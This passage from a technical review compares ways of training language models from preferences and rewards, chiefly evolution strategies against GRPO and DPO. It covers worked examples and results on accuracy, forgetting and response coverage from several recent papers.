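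In ordinary on-policy training, the policy writes both responses. Cai and colleagues did not test such pairs, so their results don't show that pairing the policy's best response with a smaller model's would work better than pairing it with another of its own. In the closest test, Geng's group found a small gain when a model learned to prefer its own responses to a smaller model's, but that experiment didn't include pairs in which the model wrote both responses.

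An older experiment is another reason for caution about small models. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) trained Falcon2-11B on individual steps of correct GSM8K solutions. They created rejected steps either by replacing every digit with a random one or by having another model write the step and then randomising its digits.

| Source of rejected steps | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 54.7% |
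| Correct step with random digits | 58.9% |
| Llama-7B, random digits | 56.1% |
| Falcon2-11B after DPO, random digits | 55.7% |
| Gemma-2B, random digits | 53.7% |

The smallest model did worst, although its one-point difference from the untrained model is within the margin of error. Replacing the digits in an otherwise correct step with random ones worked best. This turns "17 × 24 = 408" into something like "52 × 90 = 167", which a language model would hardly ever write. Like the shuffled code result, this suggests that rejected responses can be useful without resembling the policy's real mistakes. Replacing only the digits also means that the correct and altered steps differ only in their numbers.

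A noisy copy of the policy might be another good source of rejected responses, since its mistakes should keep the structure of a real attempt while being less likely under the reference model. Noisy copies would also have to supply some of the chosen responses, so that training doesn't teach the policy to distinguish responses by their source rather than their quality.

### Counting the errors that each model supplies

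For some tasks, a developer can check which errors a source produces before training on them. In *TOUMAII*, Pötzsch, Rossgoderer and colleagues (2026) released about 4.5 million preference pairs for tool calling, in which a model calls a program to do something such as look up the weather. The chosen call in each pair comes from an existing dataset. Six small models, the smallest with 350 million parameters, generated the rejected responses.

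A program sorted the rejected responses by failure type. The smallest model most often made no tool call, in up to 75% of cases, depending on the source of the chosen calls. Larger models' failures more often involved calling the right tool with the wrong arguments, in up to 50% of cases. The smallest model therefore mostly provides pairs about whether to call a tool, while the larger ones provide more pairs about how to call it.

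These categories measure disagreement with the chosen call, which isn't always an error. One rejected call differs only by using "USD" instead of "usd" for the currency, which might or might not work. The existing dataset can also contain mistakes, and more than one call may be valid.

Pötzsch and colleagues trained Granite-4.1-3B on samples of the pairs, combining DPO with imitation of the chosen calls. Average accuracy on the part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard that uses requests from real users rose from 76.5% to 77.6%. Overall accuracy fell from 37.8% to 37.0%.

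One of the drops in performance matches the contrast in the data, where the chosen response always calls a tool and many of the rejected ones don't. When no available tool was suitable, the model correctly avoided calling one in 67.5% of cases after training, down from 76.0%. Training on a different dataset left this figure at about 77%. The imitation part of the training may also have contributed to the drop, since it included no cases where the model should not call a tool. Adding such cases, with an unnecessary call as the rejected response, would provide a training signal for distinguishing them from cases that need a tool.

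## Crediting the response or crediting the weight change

When a noisy copy of a model does well, a training method can use either the copy's response or the noise in its weights. PSN-GRPO and similar methods train the clean model to make good responses more likely, then discard the noise. *Evolution strategies* (ES) instead move the clean model's weights towards the perturbations that scored well and away from those that scored badly, then discard the responses.

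### The two updates

Suppose $N$ noisy copies, with noise $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_N$, write the responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$. Both methods standardise the scores, as GRPO does. Leaving aside clipping and the correction for mismatch, crediting the response gives

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

and crediting the weight change gives

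$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where $A_i$ and $Z_i$ are the standardised scores, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes. The first update needs backpropagation to find out how each weight affects the probability of a response. The second needs only the scores and the noise, which saves a lot of memory.

Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$. In a question about a school that gave away 50 pencils, $a$ is the log-odds that the model subtracts the 50 instead of adding them, while $b$ affects only other prompts. At $(a,b)=(-2,0)$, the model subtracts 12% of the time. Two copies of the model, with noise added to their weights, answer the question, and the first gets it right.

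| | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | (1, −2) | (−1, 0) |
| Chance of subtracting | 27% | 5% |
| What it does | Subtracts | Adds |
| Standardised score | +1 | −1 |
| Gradient of the response's log-probability | (0.88, 0) | (−0.12, 0) |

With both step sizes set to 1, crediting the responses changes the weights by (0.5, 0), and crediting the noise changes them by (1, −1). Both updates make subtraction more likely. The second also lowers $b$ because the better copy happened to have a lower $b$, even though $b$ had nothing to do with the result. Averaging over more copies would shrink this accidental change.

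Suppose instead that copy 1 adds and copy 2 subtracts, which happens about 3% of the time. Crediting the responses still gives (0.5, 0), since it doesn't matter which copy wrote the correct one. Crediting the noise gives (−1, 1), which makes subtraction less likely.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) avoid this kind of luck by using greedy decoding, so every difference in score comes from the weights. They also score each copy on many prompts, because small noise often leaves the greedy response to a single prompt unchanged.

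In ES, if every copy fails a prompt, that prompt adds the same amount to every copy's score and has no effect on the update. ES therefore needs copies that score differently, just as GRPO needs responses that score differently.

### Why searching over weights looked hopeless

Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, compared the two approaches mathematically. Their parameter-space method picks a random direction $u$ of length 1, runs the policy with weights $\theta+\delta u$ and $\theta-\delta u$, and estimates the gradient of the total cost $J$ as

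$$g = \frac{d\,(J^+ - J^-)}{2\delta}\,u$$

where $d$ is the number of weights. The action-space method runs the policy up to a random time step, perturbs that one action, and finishes the episode. It then uses the derivative of the action with respect to the weights, which is known exactly, to turn the result into a weight update.

They found that bringing the expected squared length of the gradient below a tolerance $\epsilon$ (not the noise $\varepsilon$) takes at most about $d^2/\epsilon^3$ samples in parameter space and $p^2H^4/\epsilon^4$ in action space, where $p$ is the number of dimensions of an action and $H$ is the number of steps in an episode.

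The dependence on $d$ arises because a random direction captures, on average, only $1/d$ of the gradient's squared length. Multiplying by $d$ makes the estimate correct on average, but its squared length is about $d$ times that of the true gradient, so the steps have to be very small. The action-space method avoids this by using the known derivative, but it has to determine which of the $H$ actions affected the outcome.

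The bounds assume that the cost is a smooth function of the weights and that the total cost stays within a limit that doesn't grow with $H$. The action-space bound also requires continuous actions whose effects on later costs are smooth. Both bounds guarantee only a point where the gradient is small, which may not be a good policy.

Which bound is lower depends on how we count action dimensions, because tokens aren't continuous actions. For a model with 7 billion weights, $d^2$ is about $5\times10^{19}$, and at a tolerance of 0.1 the parameter-space bound is about $5\times10^{22}$ samples. If we treat each token as a one-dimensional action and the response has 1,000 tokens, $p^2H^4$ is $10^{12}$, and the action-space bound at the same tolerance is about $10^{16}$ samples, which is far lower. If we instead treat 100,000 logits as the action, the action-space bound rises to about $10^{26}$,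 which is higher than the parameter-space bound.

More importantly, these are upper bounds on the number of samples the methods need, so the actual number could be much lower.

The experiments by Vemula and colleagues fit the general pattern. Action-space search learned faster than parameter-space search when training a network of 21,840 weights to recognise handwritten digits, a single-step task. On two simulated robots with very small linear policies, parameter-space search did worse than action-space search in short episodes and better in long ones. Language models combine long episodes with an enormous number of weights, so it is unclear from these experiments which method would work better for them.

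### Populations of about thirty

Earlier work with ES used 10,000 or more noisy copies per update for networks with at most a few million weights. Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies for models with up to 8 billion weights. They compared ES with GRPO and PPO on Countdown. The GRPO column shows the better result from group sizes 8 and 30.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
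| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2% | 35.3% | 39.4% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

ES outperformed PPO and GRPO on every model with a single set of hyperparameters, while Qiu and colleagues tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each model. This is convincing evidence that ES can train a large language model, but much weaker evidence that ES is better than GRPO, because later experiments got far better results from GRPO.

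Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same ES code and 200 training examples per task. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, ES scored 53.0% and GRPO 56.4%. Both scores are well above those of Qiu and colleagues, but GRPO's rose more, to nearly four times their GRPO score. GRPO scored higher than ES in seven of the eight comparisons, across two small models and four tasks. The margin was usually no more than 3 or 4 points, but on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO scored 37.6% and ES 15.2%.

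In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) found the opposite with the newer Qwen3-4B-Instruct. After 300 updates, ES scored higher than GRPO on all four tasks.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
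| Reading comprehension (BoolQ) | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

The two methods therefore seem roughly comparable in accuracy, with the more accurate one depending on the model and on how well the developer tunes GRPO. Even comparable accuracy is surprising, because in each update Hoy and colleagues' 30 copies each answer 200 prompts, and ES reduce those 6,000 responses to 30 numbers.

### Movement in directions that don't matter

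The most common explanation is that few directions in weight space affect the reward. According to Gan and Isola's summary, Liang and colleagues found in 2026 that the fine-tuning landscape has *low-dimensional curvature*, with a small number of directions producing most of the improvement in reward. If the reward depends on only $r$ directions, random movement in the other $d-r$ doesn't affect it. The difficulty of the search then depends mainly on $r$, whereas the bound by Vemula and colleagues covers the worst case, where every weight matters.

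Hoy and colleagues worked out what this implies for the weights. In a flat direction, the scores carry no information about the noise, so each update is a random step. After $T$ updates, the expected squared distance from the starting point is about

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T-\theta_0\rVert^2 \approx \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

With their settings ($\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and $d$ of about 4 billion), the formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 updates and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the weights by only 1.0 and 1.8 on the same tasks. So almost all of the movement under ES is a random walk, like the accidental change to $b$ in the two-weight example. In their idealised model with a linear reward, at most about one part in 100 million of an update's squared length lies along the gradient.

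They also averaged the weights of the ES and GRPO models in different proportions. Accuracy didn't drop sharply for any of the mixtures, which suggests that the large distance between the two models lies mostly in directions that hardly affect these tasks.

### How worse copies can improve the model

The copies don't have to be better than the original for the model to improve. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 copies per update and 800 problems. At first, a good share of the copies beat the original. Later in training, nearly all of them were worse in every round, yet the model kept improving.

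With standardised scores, the model can move towards a copy that performs worse than the original. If the original solves 60% of the problems and two copies solve 52% and 48%, the copies score +1 and −1, so the model moves towards the first and away from the second.

The update also moves the weights much less than the noise does. With the settings that Dailey and colleagues used ($\sigma=0.001$, $\alpha=0.0005$), each copy is about 11 times as far from the original as the updated model is. If the damage from noise grows with the square of the distance, the update does about 1/120 as much damage as a copy's noise. But the update keeps much of the useful movement. A copy typically moves about 0.001 along the gradient, in the right direction only half the time. In the ideal case of a linear, exactly measured reward, the update moves 0.0005 in the right direction on average.

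Two further experiments support this account. When the noise was four or ten times smaller, more copies beat the original, but training made less progress because differences between the copies were harder to tell from chance. When Dailey and colleagues moved the model towards only the best of the 30 copies, in a step as long as a normal update, it improved less than with the full average.

The share of copies that beat the original is therefore a poor guide to whether ES will work. It is probably more relevant when the policy learns to imitate or avoid the copies' responses, because if noise makes every copy worse, those responses will also be worse on average.

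### How many copies are enough

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that larger models need fewer copies. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with either 16 or 64 copies. After 300 updates, the runs with 16 copies were 3.5 points behind for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but only 0.5 points behind at 1.5 billion and 0.3 at 3 billion. Part of this trend may be a ceiling effect, since the largest model got about 90% of the maximum reward.

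The minimum also depends on how one standardises the scores. With two copies, the standardised scores are always +1 and −1 unless the copies tie, whether they differ by one problem or a hundred, so a difference due to chance leads to as large an update as a real one. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training with two copies and right-or-wrong rewards collapsed with standardisation and recovered without it, on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. But Ba and colleagues got higher rewards with standardisation. The two results are compatible if standardisation helps with dozens of copies and harms with two.

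### Forgetting

Weight changes that don't harm performance on the training task may still damage other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a short text. Under ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its best value by the end of training. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the weight changes, which were about a thousand times larger under ES.

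Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on their four tasks one after another. Over the whole sequence, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, ES raised the score from 79.7% to 81.9%, while GRPO lowered it to 78.4%.

They describe ES as comparatively stable when each task gets only 100 updates, but the Countdown score of a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 37.4% to 20.3% after ES training on the other three tasks. With GRPO, it rose from 37.8% to 40.3%. The Llama results come from a single run, though Qwen3-4B's average over three runs with ES also fell, from 74.5% to 64.9%.

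Ba and colleagues disagree that large weight changes necessarily cause forgetting. In their experiments, ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. When they reset weight changes to zero, starting with the smallest, accuracy on the training task stayed broadly stable until they had reset most of the changes. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on five other tasks, where average pass@32 rose with ES and fell with GRPO. They suggest that Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting to a small training set.

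Pass@32 can miss some forgetting, however, because a model can become less reliable and still get a question right once in 32 attempts. On the same five tasks, average pass@1 for the three models changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points with ES and by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 points with GRPO. Neither method caused serious forgetting here, but GRPO had slightly better pass@1 results with every model.

The random-walk formula suggests that stopping earlier or using more copies would limit the distance. The distance grows with the square root of the number of updates, so the 300 or so updates that Abdi and colleagues made after performance on Countdown levelled off increased it by almost 60% for little benefit. Doubling the number of copies reduces the distance by about 29% but doubles the computation per update.

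### Coverage after training

The best argument for ES in preference training may be that it keeps the trained model's responses varied. Ba and colleagues compared ES using 32 copies with GRPO using eight responses per prompt, to match the computation. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@32. The first three models were trained on GSM8K and evaluated on six tests. The last was trained on harder mathematics problems and evaluated on four mathematics tests.

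| Model | Before training | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 / 80.2 | 42.9 / 79.9 | 41.5 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 / 78.6 | 47.1 / 77.0 | 45.9 / 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 / 83.0 | 61.0 / 81.5 | 59.6 / 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.7 / 77.4 | 52.9 / 78.0 | 49.9 / 78.9 |

ES had the higher pass@32 every time, and GRPO had the higher pass@1. But ES raised pass@32 by at most 1.8 points over the untrained model, so it mainly preserved coverage. The models also learned less from ES, which may partly explain why they kept their coverage. A fairer test would stop GRPO when its pass@1 matches that of ES, then compare pass@32.

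*Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence, from models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On GSM8K, ES typically overtook reinforcement learning at about two attempts per problem, and its lead grew with more attempts. With enough attempts, the untrained Qwen2.5 models also overtook the versions trained with reinforcement learning, but not those trained with ES.

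Several of these researchers also worked on *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, so it helps that Ba's group independently found the same pattern. For the larger models, Hayes and colleagues compared their own ES-trained models with models that other groups had trained, so some of the difference may come from the training recipes. They also tested every model at just one temperature, 0.6. A higher temperature might help the models trained with reinforcement learning more than the ES-trained ones, since their distributions are narrower.

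Ba and colleagues explain the wider coverage with an argument similar to the earlier one for separate noise draws. A set of responses, one from each of several different noisy copies, is at least as likely to include a correct answer as the same number of responses from one model with the same average accuracy. This argument covers only the noisy copies, so to extend it to the trained model, they have to assume that the update preserves most of the copies' combined advantage.

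If ES do keep responses varied, running them before GRPO could produce more groups with both right and wrong answers. Ba and colleagues tried this by splitting the same number of updates between the two methods. For the DeepSeek model, ES followed by GRPO gave a pass@32 of 79.2, the highest of any method, and a pass@1 of 52.3. For Llama-3.2-3B, the same sequence gave a pass@32 of 76.5, lower than GRPO alone.

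### Preference labels as a comparison of two models

All of these experiments used automatic checks. Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, credit weight changes using preference labels instead. Each update of their method, ZPG, has five steps:

1. Add a small perturbation $\mu v$ to the policy's weights, where $v$ is a random direction of length 1.
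2. Generate $N$ pairs of responses, with one response in each pair from the original policy and one from the perturbed policy.
3. Ask $M$ raters which response in each pair is better.
4. Convert the share who prefer the perturbed policy's response into a difference in reward, and average over the pairs.
5. Move the weights along $v$ if the average is positive and against it if the average is negative.

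Under the Bradley–Terry model, step 4 converts a preference rate into a reward difference by taking the log-odds. If 73% of raters prefer the perturbed policy's response, that response's reward is higher by $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.

In ZPG, a label is evidence about which *model* is better, whereas in DPO a label for a single pair shows which response to favour. The worse model can win a pair by luck, as in the reversed two-weight example, so only the average over many pairs is informative in ZPG. The upper bound on the number of labels is therefore very large. It grows with $d^8H^3/\epsilon^5$, and for 7 billion weights $d^8$ alone is about $6\times10^{78}$. Such a bound may be a poor guide to practice, since ES succeeded with 30 copies, but ES could score every response exactly without collecting labels.

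Zhang and Ying tested ZPG only in a simulated 5 × 5 grid, with a policy of 100 parameters. Each update used a million judgements, from 1,000 simulated raters on each of 1,000 pairs. ZPG earned an average reward of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a reward model, 1.71 for online DPO and −4.13 for ordinary DPO. These results are weak evidence about language models. The grid reversed 40% of the agent's moves at random, which violates an assumption behind DPO. Appending a token to a text involves no such randomness, so ZPG would lose that advantage.

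### Preference labels as a test of a weight change

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ComPO*, use existing preference pairs. Their method perturbs the weights and checks whether the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely. They call this check a *comparison oracle*. The model then moves towards the average of the perturbations that meet both conditions.

As in DPO, the label marks one response as better than the other. Here it tests whether a weight change is consistent with that ranking. The perturbed models don't generate responses, so they can't add a new candidate or expose an error that both responses share.

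The aim is to avoid likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses less likely. A small calculation shows why it should work. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected responses' log-probabilities, as before. For very small perturbations, the average successful one points along

$$\frac{g_w}{\lVert g_w\rVert} - \frac{g_l}{\lVert g_l\rVert}$$

while DPO moves along $g_w-g_l$. In the earlier example, the squared lengths were 4 and 9 and the product was 5, and DPO lowered both log-probabilities. Along the direction above, the chosen response's log-probability changes in proportion to $2-5/3$, or +0.33, and the rejected one's in proportion to $5/2-3$, or −0.5. Dividing each gradient by its length is enough to fix the problem. Backpropagation could compute this direction exactly, so the benefit doesn't depend on random perturbations.

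In practice, Chen and colleagues perturb only the output layer, with 1,600 to 1,800 perturbations per update, and ignore the smallest entries of the result. They first run DPO on pairs whose two responses have clearly different log-probabilities under the reference model, then apply ComPO to 100 of the remaining pairs. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 32.6% with ordinary DPO to 35.8%, and three other models gained 1.3 to 2.0 points. These figures are the best of five runs, so they overstate the benefit.

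For one pair that Chen and colleagues tracked on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen response's log-probability rose from −46.76 to −46.73 and the rejected one's fell from −47.41 to −47.52. Both changes are in the right direction but tiny. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that doesn't correct for length, Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. They think this is because the model's responses became shorter.
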